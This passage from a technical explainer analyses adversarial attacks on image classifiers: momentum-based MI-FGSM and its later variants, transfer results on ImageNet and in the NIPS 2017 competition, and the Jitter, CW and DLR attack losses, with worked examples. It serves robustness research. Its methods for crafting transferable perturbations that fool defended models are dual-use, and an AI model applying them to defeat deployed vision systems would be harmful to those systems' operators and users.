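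Suppose an image has two pixel values, T = 3 and μ = 1, and the normalised gradients at the three steps are (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, −0.2) and (0.6, 0.4):

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM step | Accumulated gradient | MI-FGSM step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+, +) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+, +) |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.2) | (+, −) | (1.4, 0.2) | (+, +) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+, +) | (2.0, 0.6) | (+, +) |

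I-FGSM moves the second pixel value up, down and up again, and ends at (ε, ε/3). MI-FGSM outvotes the brief reversal and ends at (ε, ε). It would have reversed too with a μ below 0.5, because the remembered 0.4 would then have shrunk to less than 0.2. (The table gives both attacks the same gradients for simplicity. In a real run the gradients would differ as soon as the images did.)

### Why normalise if only the sign is used?

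Dividing a gradient by its norm doesn't change its signs, so the division would have no effect in I-FGSM. MI-FGSM takes the signs of a sum of gradients, in which larger gradients count more. Dong and colleagues added the division because they noticed that gradient sizes varied between iterations.

With cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient is likely to vary widely during an attack. The gradient with respect to the logits has an L1 norm of 2(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. This norm is 0.02 when p_y is 99% and 1.98 when p_y is 1%, which is 99 times larger. The gradient with respect to the pixels also depends on the rest of the network, so it won't change by exactly the same factor. But it will often be much smaller early in the attack, when the classifier is still confident and correct, than later on.

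Suppose the first gradient in the example had been 100 times smaller, (0.006, 0.004), and the attack had not normalised it. After two steps, the second entry of the sum would be 0.004 − 0.2 = −0.196, and MI-FGSM would reverse just as I-FGSM does. With normalisation, the first gradient keeps its full weight in the sum. Dong and colleagues say any other norm would also work.

Momentum can also slow an attack down. On the two-pixel loss used earlier for FGSM and PGD, four I-FGSM steps of 0.25 lead from the clean image to (1, −0.25), where the loss is 1.375. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 goes through (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25) to (1, 0), where the loss is 1. MI-FGSM falls behind because it raises the second pixel again after the gradient for that pixel has fallen to zero, then reverses that change in the next step. If both attacks continued with clipping, I-FGSM would reach the best corner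 after seven steps in total and MI-FGSM after eight.

So following every change in the gradient's direction works better on this loss, but it may transfer less well if some of those changes occur only in the surrogate.

### The ImageNet experiment

Dong and colleagues tested this on seven ImageNet classifiers. Four were undefended: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet v2-152. The other three were trained with ensemble adversarial training, a version of adversarial training that also uses adversarial examples computed on other models. It is meant to protect a network against transferred attacks in particular.

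The test set was 1,000 validation images that all seven networks classified correctly when clean, so errors from before the attack don't inflate the rates. The budget was 16/255, twice the usual 8/255, and both iterative attacks took ten steps, with μ = 1 for MI-FGSM. These are the success rates of images computed on Inception v3:

| Model tested | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
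| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training (3 models) | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training (4 models) | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum roughly doubles the transfer rate of I-FGSM in every row below the first. The absolute gain on the defended networks is small, though, and at least 84% of the images still failed against them.

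The white-box row shows little about the effect of momentum because I-FGSM had already reached 100%. On each of the other three surrogates, the white-box success rates of I-FGSM and MI-FGSM were also within 0.1 points of each other. In white-box attacks, MI-FGSM improves only on FGSM, although Dong and colleagues claim higher success rates in both white-box and transfer attacks.

MI-FGSM transferred better than FGSM and I-FGSM for all 12 combinations of an undefended surrogate and a different undefended target. I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in ten of the 12 cases and slightly better in the other two, where the surrogate was Inception v4 or Inception-ResNet v2 and the target was Inception v3.

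Other groups later obtained similar figures. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, used the same budget and number of steps on another 1,000 images. They measured transfer rates from Inception v3 to Inception v4 of 25.7% for FGSM, 20.3% for I-FGSM and 44.5% for MI-FGSM. Dong and colleagues' table has no PGD column, but Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) ran PGD between the same two networks in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. Its transfer rate was 17.3%, slightly below I-FGSM's 20.7%, so a random start did not help there. In some later benchmarks, however, PGD transfers better than MI-FGSM.

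Dong and colleagues also varied the budget from 1 to 40 levels out of 255, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet v2-152 as the target. The transfer rates of all three attacks grew roughly in proportion to the budget, and MI-FGSM's grew fastest, so it can reach a given transfer rate with a less visible perturbation. The rates at 16/255 are also probably much higher than the same attacks would reach at 8/255. The step size stayed at one level, so larger budgets also came with more iterations, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

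### Underfitting and overfitting

Dong and colleagues explain these results by analogy with model training. FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it relies on a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate within the perturbation budget. I-FGSM "overfits" it, as a model can memorise peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Networks trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between the classes, but each one also has exceptional regions around an image where it errs and other networks don't. An attack that follows every change in the gradient can end up in one of these regions, and keeping a steadier direction should make that less likely.

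The claim about FGSM is well supported, because FGSM failed on more than a quarter of the images against the surrogate model used to compute its gradients, while ten gradient steps succeeded on all of them.

The main evidence that I-FGSM overfits to the surrogate is an experiment that varied the number of steps from one to ten. With one step, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are the same attack, and 28.2% of their images transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4. I-FGSM's transfer rate gradually fell with more steps, to 22.8% at ten, while MI-FGSM's stayed high and was 48.8% at ten. Fitting I-FGSM's images more closely to the surrogate thus made them less effective against the other model.

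The results for different values of μ fit the account even better. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and the transfer rate to each undefended target rose to a single peak near μ = 1 and then fell. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM. At μ = 2 the first of ten gradients has 512 times the weight of the last, and more weight than the other nine together, so the attack mostly repeats its first step. FGSM covers the same distance in a single step. Raising μ therefore moves the attack from I-FGSM towards FGSM, and it transfers best in between.

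The direct evidence that Dong and colleagues offer is less informative. They computed the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is close to 1 when two perturbations point the same way, and found that MI-FGSM's direction was more stable than I-FGSM's. But the update rule nearly guarantees this. With μ = 1, two successive gradient totals share every gradient except the newest, so few signs can change late in the run. The measurement shows that momentum steadies the attack, but it doesn't show that this steadiness makes the images transfer.

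It also doesn't show that I-FGSM ends in the exceptional regions that the explanation requires. Dong and colleagues call these regions "poor local maxima". Since I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on every image, "poor" must mean poor for transfer, which is what the explanation is supposed to account for.

The comparison with training is an explicit analogy, in which the adversarial image corresponds to the model being trained, the surrogate to the training data and the target to the test data. The analogy suggests that other methods for making trained models generalise might also make attacks transfer. Several of them do, but that doesn't establish that attacks transfer for the same reason that trained models generalise.

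### Two other explanations

A simpler possible explanation, which Dong and colleagues mention in passing, is that MI-FGSM transfers better partly because it makes larger changes. With steps of ε/T, a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if it moves in the same direction at every step, and each reversal leaves it closer to where it started. In the three-step example above, I-FGSM's perturbation has a Euclidean length of 1.05ε and MI-FGSM's 1.41ε, although both respect the same L∞ budget.

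Perturbation size can't fully explain why MI-FGSM transfers better. FGSM changes practically every pixel value by the full ε, so no attack with the same budget can make a much longer perturbation, yet MI-FGSM transferred at 48.8% and FGSM at 28.2%. Size could still account for part of the gap between MI-FGSM and I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues repeated their experiment with a limit on Euclidean length instead, and the one-step, iterative and momentum attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 at 41.0%, 39.9% and 67.6%, respectively. This result doesn't settle whether size contributes to the gap, because each step had a fixed length of ε/T, and an attack that changes direction ends up closer to the clean image than one that moves in a straight line.

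In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) proposed that images transfer worse when their pixel changes depend more on one another. They measure this dependence with the interaction, a quantity from game theory. For two pixels, this is the effect of changing both minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone. On the two-pixel loss, the interaction is the product term, −2δ₁δ₂. It is −2 after FGSM, +0.5 after four steps of I-FGSM and 0 after four steps of MI-FGSM.

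They generated perturbations of equal Euclidean length on ResNet and DenseNet classifiers and tested each on networks of the other type. Perturbations with larger interactions on the surrogate tended to transfer worse. They also proved that multi-step attacks produce larger average interactions than a single step of roughly the same total size, and that momentum reduces these interactions.

The proof covers a simplified attack that uses the plain average of the gradients so far, without normalisation or signs. A second proof, in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), also leaves out the normalisation, the signs and the clipping, on the grounds that many attacks share them. These omissions matter for MI-FGSM because the normalisation determines how much each past gradient counts and the sign determines how far each pixel moves.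 The theory also doesn't explain why MI-FGSM should transfer better than FGSM, since it predicts small interactions for single-step attacks too.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

If an image that suits one surrogate too closely transfers badly, an obvious remedy is to use more surrogates. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of several networks and computed a single cross-entropy loss from the result:

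$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x)$$

Here l_k(x) are the logits of network k, and the weights w_k add up to one. With Inception v4 as the target, the transfer rates were as follows:

| Surrogate | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 28.1% | 20.8% | 62.1% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 28.2% | 22.7% | 48.9% |
| All three, logits averaged | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |

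For I-FGSM, using all three surrogates helped about as much as adding momentum on the best single one (61.0% against 62.1%), and doing both helped most. I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM from each surrogate alone, but much better from the three together. This is good evidence for the overfitting account, because an adversarial example fitted closely to three networks at once depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them. Using three surrogates takes three times as many forward and backward passes, and the attacker needs three suitable networks.

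Dong and colleagues compared averaging the networks' logits with averaging their probabilities and averaging their losses. Averaging the logits gave the best transfer rate in all 12 comparisons, sometimes by about ten points. They argue that logits preserve more detail about each network's output. Another likely reason is that the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes for a network that is still confident and correct. If the attack averages the losses, the networks it has already fooled dominate the gradient, and the others contribute very little. Averaging the logits leaves only one softmax, so a confident network's contribution can't vanish in this way.

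The defended networks were harder to fool. Dong and colleagues held out one of them at a time and attacked the other six networks together for 20 steps. MI-FGSM's transfer rates to the three held-out networks were 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3%, about twice I-FGSM's. The best single surrogate reached 26.1%, 21.7% and 15.7%. The six surrogates always included two defended networks, so an attacker with only undefended surrogates should expect lower transfer rates.

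Targeted attacks rarely transferred, even with six surrogates and a budget of 48/255. A held-out undefended network assigned the chosen label to between 11% and 18% of MI-FGSM's images, and a defended one to fewer than 1%.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

MI-FGSM became well known by winning a competition that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 unpublished images and tested every submitted defence on the results. The attackers couldn't query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer. An attack could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255, with the limit chosen at random for each batch of 100 images. It had 500 seconds to process a batch.

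The untargeted track had 91 entries. An attack's score was the share of its images that the defences misclassified, averaged over all defences:

| Entry | Average score | Score on the most resistant defence | Median time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: Dong and colleagues' team | 78.2% | 13.6% | 423 s |
| 2nd | 77.7% | 34.1% | 421 s |
| 3rd | 77.4% | 27.2% | 497 s |
| 4th | 76.9% | 13.5% | 76 s |
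| FGSM baseline | 34.6% | 1.7% | 17 s |

The winning entry finished narrowly ahead of the second-place entry, whose worst result against any single defence was much better than the winner's worst. The fourth-place entry scored within 1.3 points of the winner and took less than a fifth of the time.

The winning entry's 43-point lead over the FGSM baseline also includes the effect of its surrogates, so it doesn't measure momentum alone. The entry ran ten steps of MI-FGSM on eight surrogates at once, four of them adversarially trained, and no other entry in the competition differed from it only in lacking momentum.

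The same team won the targeted track with 40.2%, using a different update rule. This rule divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, and moved pixels by up to two steps at a time depending on the size of the accumulated gradient. The team had seen no transfer of targeted attacks, so it attacked several commonly used models directly. This could work only against defences built on one of those models or a very similar one.

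*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested the winning MI-FGSM configuration against reproductions of the top defences and the official baselines, and measured an average success rate of 66.4%. Randomly resizing and padding the image before computing each gradient raised this to 73.0%.

### Later versions of the rule

Several later attacks keep MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient and signed step but change the gradient that goes into the total. Lin and colleagues adapted Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a variant of momentum that looks ahead. Their NI-FGSM first jumps along the accumulated gradient and computes the new gradient there:

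$$x^{\mathrm{ahead}} = x^{t} + \alpha\,\mu\, g^{t}$$

The step still starts from the current image. If the accumulated gradient is about to move the image too far, the gradient computed further ahead can correct it one step earlier.

As written, this formula would have almost no effect. The absolute entries of g add up to at most nine before the tenth step, and an image of 299×299 pixels has 268,203 values, so the jump would change pixel values by less than a ten-thousandth of a level on average. The published gains suggest that the code scales the gradient differently, probably by dividing by the mean of its absolute entries instead of their sum. This multiplies every gradient by the same constant, which makes no difference to MI-FGSM but makes the jump in NI-FGSM at least comparable to a normal step.

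Wang, Lin and colleagues questioned whether the accumulated gradient is the best direction for looking ahead, since it contains so much old information. Their PI-FGSM looks ahead along the previous gradient only. Their EMI-FGSM (for "enhanced momentum") averages the gradients at 11 points on a line through the current image, some ahead of it and some behind.

In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, Wang and He (2021) instead sampled random points around the image. At each step, their VMI-FGSM averages the gradients at 20 random points near the current image and subtracts the gradient at the image itself. It adds this difference to the next step's gradient before normalising. If the gradient at one step is unusual for its neighbourhood, the correction moves the next gradient back towards what is typical there.

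Both groups used Inception v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives a range where both measured the same attack, and the defended target is the Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training on three models:

| Attack | Gradients per step | Transfer to Inception v4 | Transfer to the defended Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 43.6–44.5% | 13.1–13.4% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 51.7–51.9% | 13.4–13.5% |
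| PI-FGSM | 1 | 60.2% | 14.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 71.7% | 32.8% |

Looking ahead improves transfer to the undefended network without extra gradients, but does very little against the defended one. Sampling helps on both, and the random sampling of VMI-FGSM helps most on the defended network, but it raises the number of gradients per run from ten to 210. Dong and colleagues needed only 30 gradients to reach 81.2% on Inception v4 using plain MI-FGSM with three surrogates, so an attacker with several networks will probably gain more by using them than by sampling around a single image.

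Methods other than changing the momentum also improve transfer to defended models, and may matter more. Lin and colleagues computed adversarial images on four undefended networks and tested them on six defences, including the three best from the 2017 competition. MI-FGSM succeeded 38.9% of the time on average. An attack that makes the perturbation less sensitive to resizing and shifting the image reached 75.6%, and adding Nesterov's look-ahead and several dimmed copies of the image raised this to 90.3%.

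## What does the Jitter attack change?

Jitter changes the loss but, unlike momentum, keeps the update rule the same. Papers still tend to list it as a separate attack. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), for example, includes it in a set of eight attacks with FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM.

### Few wrong classes, and logits of awkward size

Schwinn and colleagues designed Jitter after studying how attacks fail on models trained to resist them. They attacked CIFAR-10 models with APGD and recorded the wrong label each image received. Most errors involved a few pairs of classes. Some pairs look alike, such as cats and dogs, and others often share a background, such as planes and ships.

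Schwinn and colleagues' 2023 journal version of the study found the same on datasets with more classes. They tabulated every true class against every wrong label the images received. Only 17% of the cells for CIFAR-100 and 1.4% for ImageNet were above zero, although a perfectly varied attack could have filled 100% and 7.2%. An attack that keeps trying the same few labels may miss an easier one. Schwinn and colleagues wanted a single run to provide some of the variety of separate targeted runs.

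The other observation was about the size of the logits. PGD with cross-entropy overstated the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models by more than seven percentage points compared with stronger attacks. Two of the models, by Mustafa and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues, were unusually confident, averaging 0.948 compared with 0.666 for most other models. The other two, by Jin and Rinard and by Pang and colleagues, had logits close to zero and never gave any class a probability above about 0.51.

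Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted label, but it does change the cross-entropy gradient, which is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

The attack lowers the true class's logit with weight 1 − p_y and raises each wrong class's logit with a weight equal to its probability. In the table below, the true class comes first and the three sets of logits differ only in scale:

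| Logits | Cross-entropy | Gradient weights of the two wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| (0.04, 0.02, 0.01) | 1.08 | 0.332 and 0.329 |
| (4, 2, 1) | 0.17 | 0.114 and 0.042 |
| (400, 200, 100) | 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the last row, the exact loss is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then also zero, so the attack doesn't update the image. Croce and Hein saw this in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD barely worked until they divided the logits by a constant. The model classified 81.30% of the clean images correctly and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% under a targeted attack with a different loss.

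It's less obvious why very small logits cause trouble. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss hardly changes from one step to the next, but a signed step ignores the size of the gradient, so this probably isn't the full explanation. Another possible reason is that the attack raises both wrong classes almost equally, as in the first row, instead of concentrating on the one closest to overtaking the true class.

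### The CW and DLR losses

Two earlier losses already addressed the problem of scale. The CW (Carlini-Wagner) loss, which Mądry and colleagues also tried with PGD, drops the softmax:

$$\mathrm{CW}(z,y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

The loss is positive when the image is misclassified and negative when it is classified correctly. For the logits (4, 2, 1) it is −2. Its gradient always has weight −1 on the true class and +1 on the runner-up (the wrong class with the highest logit), so it doesn't vanish when the classifier is confident. However, the loss value still grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient.

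Their own DLR loss (Difference of Logits Ratio) divides this gap by another one:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(z,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is −0.67 in all three rows of the table. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it either.

The division also changes the direction of the gradient. For logits (4, 2, 1), the gradient weights the three logits in the ratio −1 to +3 to −2, so the attack mainly raises the runner-up and also lowers the third class.

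On the 43 models that Croce and Hein used to test APGD, replacing cross-entropy with the CW loss lowered average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 49.46%, and DLR lowered it to 48.53%. On individual models, robust accuracy under CW was up to 21 points higher than under DLR, which makes CW the weaker attack there, and it was never more than five points lower.

### The Jitter loss in four parts

Jitter first divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them, then multiplies by a scale factor s and applies softmax:

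$$u = s\,\frac{z}{\|z\|_\infty}, \qquad q = \mathrm{softmax}(u)$$

With s = 10, all three sets of logits in the table become (10, 5, 2.5), and the probabilities q are 0.993, 0.0067 and 0.0005. Schwinn and colleagues tried values of s between 2 and 20, found little difference and used 10 throughout.

Unlike DLR, this rescaling is affected by adding the same constant to every logit. Adding 100 to each of the logits (4, 2, 1) leaves the classifier's ordinary probabilities unchanged, but the rescaled logits become roughly (10, 9.8, 9.7) and the true class's rescaled probability falls from 0.993 to 0.39. A large offset shared by all of a model's logits could therefore bring back the problem of nearly equal weights.

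Jitter then replaces cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between q and the one-hot label Y, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. This distance ranges from 0, when all the probability is on the true class, to √2 (about 1.41), when it is all on one wrong class.

Jitter then adds fresh Gaussian noise n, with standard deviation σ, to every entry of q at each forward pass:

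$$L = \| q + n - Y \|_2$$

The last part applies only after the image is misclassified. From then on, the attack divides the loss by the size of the perturbation δ:

$$L_{\mathrm{Jitter}} = \begin{cases} L \,/\, \|\delta\|_p & \text{if the image is misclassified} \\ L & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker can now raise the loss by shrinking the perturbation. With the Euclidean norm, a pixel value moves back towards its original value if

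$$\frac{L\,|\delta_i|}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

is larger than the rate at which L would rise if that value moved further out. Pixels that contribute little to the error therefore return to normal. The attack replaces a saved adversarial image only with another that also fools the model, so looking for a smaller perturbation can't lose a success.

The PGD-style pseudo-code printed in the 2023 version omits this safeguard and returns the last image. It also passes the clean image to the classifier at every iteration instead of the current one, which is almost certainly a mistake. Anyone implementing Jitter from this pseudo-code has to correct both problems.

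Other papers change the last part. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* divides by the perturbation size at every iteration after the first, whether or not the image has been misclassified. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which uses Jitter for adversarial training, divides by a fixed factor β instead. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the sign of any gradient entry, so in a PGD-type rule this wouldn't change the direction of a step.

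### How the noise changes the gradient

Let r = q + n − Y be the list of differences whose length the loss measures. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rescaled logit of class j is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = \frac{q_j}{L}\,\big(r_j - \bar r\big), \qquad \bar r = \sum_i q_i r_i$$

For a wrong class, r_j is q_j + n_j. A wrong class that happens to draw high noise gets more weight in that step, and one that draws low noise gets less. Take rescaled probabilities of 0.6 for the true class and 0.3 and 0.1 for two wrong ones. Leaving out the common factor 1/L, the weights are:

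| Noise on the three outputs | True class | First wrong class | Second wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.156 | 0.132 | 0.024 |
| 0, −0.1, +0.1 | −0.144 | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| 0, +0.1, −0.1 | −0.168 | 0.156 | 0.012 |

Without noise, the first wrong class has 5.5 times the weight of the second. The two noise draws change that ratio to 3 and 13. The attack emphasizes different classes at different steps, but the factor q_j still keeps the weight of very unlikely classes small.

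When the classifier is confident, noise largely determines the direction of Jitter's steps. With probabilities of 0.993, 0.0067 and 0.0005, the noise-free part of the bracket for the first wrong class is 0.014, while the noise typically contributes about 0.14 at σ = 0.1. As a result, the attack raises that class in about 54% of steps and lowers it in 46%. Early steps can be close to random, and the gradient becomes reliable only once the image has moved nearer to another class.

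The same noise would not help an attack that uses cross-entropy. That loss depends only on the true class's output, so noise on the other outputs has no effect. Noise on the true class's output multiplies the gradient by a positive number, as long as the noisy probability stays above zero, and this doesn't change a signed step. Schwinn and colleagues found that noise didn't improve the cross-entropy attack.

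### The 2021 results

The preprint's results come from the test described earlier, in which 100-step APGD attacks on 19 CIFAR-10 models differed only in their loss. Both versions of the study cover only white-box attacks, and neither reports a transfer rate.

Jitter gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 19 models. Its median lead was about 0.5 points over the next-best loss and 2.4 points over cross-entropy alone. Its largest lead over the next-best loss was 13.8 points, on the model by Jin and Rinard, where robust accuracy was 21.33% with DLR and 7.54% with Jitter. That model is very unusual, and the second-largest lead was 2.3 points.

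Schwinn and colleagues used the same unusual model to test the parts of the loss separately. The 2023 version added results for noisy versions of DLR and CW:

| Loss used in APGD | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 18.29% |
| Euclidean distance on rescaled logits | 18.13% |
| Euclidean distance on rescaled logits, with noise | 7.54% |
| DLR | 21.22% |
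| DLR with noise | 7.61% |
| CW | 47.78% |
| CW with noise | 35.21% |

Rescaling accounts for 34 points of the 45-point gap between cross-entropy and Jitter, and noise accounts for nearly all the rest. Switching to Euclidean distance gains only 0.16 points by itself, but it makes the noise useful. Rescaling would presumably matter much less on a model with logits of ordinary size.

CW did badly even though it puts all its positive weight on the runner-up, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small logits cause trouble by spreading the gradient over too many classes. DLR and Jitter's rescaling both divide by a number computed from the image's own logits, and this changes the direction of the gradient. For the logits (4, 2, 1), cross-entropy on rescaled logits raises the runner-up with about twice the weight it uses to lower the true class, and DLR with three times. Under CW the two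 weights are equal. This difference may be why DLR and rescaling succeed where CW fails, but the ablation doesn't test it.

A larger computing budget helped Jitter on a few models but barely helped on the others. Using five restarts of 200 iterations, which takes ten times as many gradient computations as the standard run, cut robust accuracy from 7.54% to 1.03% on Jin and Rinard's model and from 47.85% to 43.62% on Ding and colleagues' model, but the median drop was only 0.3 points. Even with this larger budget, DLR was weaker than Jitter's standard run on every model, though the difference was less than half a point on several.

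The study didn't compare the 1,000-gradient version of Jitter with a targeted attack run against several classes in turn. Croce and Hein had already published results for such an attack, APGD with a targeted version of DLR, using nine target classes and 100 iterations for each, or 900 gradients in all. Seven models appear to be the same in both papers, since their robust accuracies under APGD with cross-entropy agree to within about 0.1 points. On all seven, the targeted attack reduced robust accuracy more than Jitter did, by between 0.16 and 1.9 points. The largest difference was on Ding and colleagues' model (41.74% against 43.62%). Jitter therefore recovers some of the benefit of trying many target classes, but an attacker who can compute about a thousand gradients per image does better with the targeted attack.

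### What changed in the 2023 version

The journal version covers 30 models: 21 for CIFAR-10, seven for CIFAR-100 and two for ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255. It also adds two rival attacks, B&B and FMN (Fast Minimum Norm), both of which look for the smallest perturbation that works. The table gives Jitter's lead in points of robust accuracy, worked out from the published results:

| Dataset | Models | Lead over cross-entropy | Lead over the best other attack |
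|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21 | median 2.3 (0.1 to 44.7) | median 0.5 (−0.1 to 11.8) |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | median 3.4 (0.8 to 4.6) | median 0.8 (0.4 to 1.4) |
| ImageNet | 2 | 0.7 and 1.8 | 0.4 and 1.8 |

Jitter's lead over cross-entropy is somewhat larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. This fits the idea that variety helps more when there are more wrong classes, but seven models are too few to settle it, and the training methods also differ between the datasets. On one CIFAR-100 model by Cui and colleagues, robust accuracy was 34.01% under cross-entropy and 29.45% under Jitter. The study has no results for Tiny ImageNet.

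Jitter's largest lead over the next-best attack fell from 13.8 to 11.8 points because B&B did better than DLR on Jin and Rinard's model. Jitter was best on all 30 models according to the abstract, but on 29 according to the text. The exception is the model by Mustafa and colleagues, where every attack except cross-entropy reduced accuracy to almost zero. Jitter reduced it to 0.14%, while B&B and FMN reduced it to zero.

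Schwinn and colleagues also report that Jitter reached the same success rate 49% faster than cross-entropy on average, and 35% faster than DLR. Each step still requires one gradient computation, so the speedup comes from needing fewer steps.

### Is more variety the reason it works?

Jitter produced 36% more distinct pairs of true class and wrong label than cross-entropy, 52% more than CW and 155% more than DLR. DLR's poor result makes sense because its gradient raises the score of the runner-up class while lowering that of the third-ranked class.

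Jitter also produced 57% more pairs than its own loss without noise, so the variety seems to come from the noise rather than the Euclidean distance. Adding noise to CW and DLR increased their variety by 49% and 56%. Variety and success rose together, but this doesn't show that variety caused the success, since an attack that fools the model on more images will tend to reach more wrong labels.

Schwinn and colleagues offer further evidence that Jitter explores more. They followed the straight line from the clean image to the finished adversarial one. On images that fooled every model they analysed, the average CW loss became positive 48% of the way along for DLR and 87% of the way for Jitter. They conclude that noise helps Jitter find directions that look poor at first. But Jitter also shrinks its perturbation once it has succeeded, and the line to an image just past the decision boundary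 crosses that boundary late whatever path the attack took, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### The size of the perturbation

Schwinn and colleagues chose the Euclidean norm for the last part of the loss. In both the preprint and the journal version, Jitter's perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 0.19, compared with 0.52 for cross-entropy. The preprint describes Jitter's perturbations as 2.85 times smaller than the average for rival attacks, and the journal version as 4.20 times smaller. The journal figure is higher because its average includes B&B and FMN, whose perturbations had average lengths of 1.29 and 1.09 after 100 iterations.

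On a CIFAR image, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full budget has a length of 1.74. The average for cross-entropy is 0.52, which is surprisingly low, perhaps because failed attacks counted as zero.

The division that helps make Jitter's perturbations smaller can be added to any loss. When Schwinn and colleagues added it to cross-entropy and CW, those perturbations shrank too, though Jitter's were still the smallest on average. They attribute this to Jitter succeeding earlier, which leaves more iterations for shrinking the perturbation. Smaller perturbations don't raise the success rate for an attacker who only has to stay within an L∞ budget.

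### Does tuning the noise explain the lead?

Schwinn and colleagues tuned Jitter's noise level, σ, for each model on 100 images, choosing from five values between 0 and 0.2. Fitting σ to these images is unlikely to have distorted the results much, because if they came from the CIFAR-10 test set, they made up only 1% of it. Tuning added about 1% to the running time, by the paper's estimate. Values of σ between 0.05 and 0.2 gave similar success rates, while values above 0.25 did worse on average than no noise. But neither version of the paper reports results for one fixed σ, and "similar" is too vague to show whether Jitter's typical lead of half a point would remain.

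Chance variation between runs looks smaller than the typical lead, because the models' robust accuracy under Jitter changed by at most 0.15 points on the 19 models common to both versions.

In a harder test on the 28 CIFAR models, the journal version uses noise with the older CW and DLR losses as well. Jitter was stronger than both noisy versions on 18 models, including all seven for CIFAR-100, where its median lead was 0.5 points. On the other ten, all for CIFAR-10, noisy CW or noisy DLR did better, mostly by a few tenths of a point. Noise helped CW on every model. The paper says noise never hurt DLR, but its table shows three cases where DLR got slightly worse, by up to 0.19 points.

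On CIFAR-10, most of Jitter's usual lead over CW comes from its noise, which can also be added to CW. Jitter's lead over plain cross-entropy is much more reliable, because cross-entropy can't benefit from the noise and the gap is usually several times larger.

A later loss, the probability margin, achieves similar gains over cross-entropy without any noise. Xie, Zheng and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024). It is the highest wrong class's probability minus the true class's probability. With 100 PGD steps on eight CIFAR-100 models, it reduced robust accuracy by 2.0 to 4.6 points more than cross-entropy did. It also outperformed CW and DLR on all 29 models tested. The comparison did not include Jitter, and most of the models are newer than those in Schwinn and colleagues' study, so the two sets of results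 don't show which loss is stronger.

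## How do step counts, step sizes and software defaults affect the comparison?

Schwinn and colleagues gave every loss the same update rule, the same budget and the same 100 steps. In a table that compares FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and Jitter, all three may differ between attacks. An attack labelled "PGD" can use anywhere from two gradient computations per image to several thousand, and code labelled "Jitter" can differ from the published attack in half a dozen ways.

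### What each attack costs

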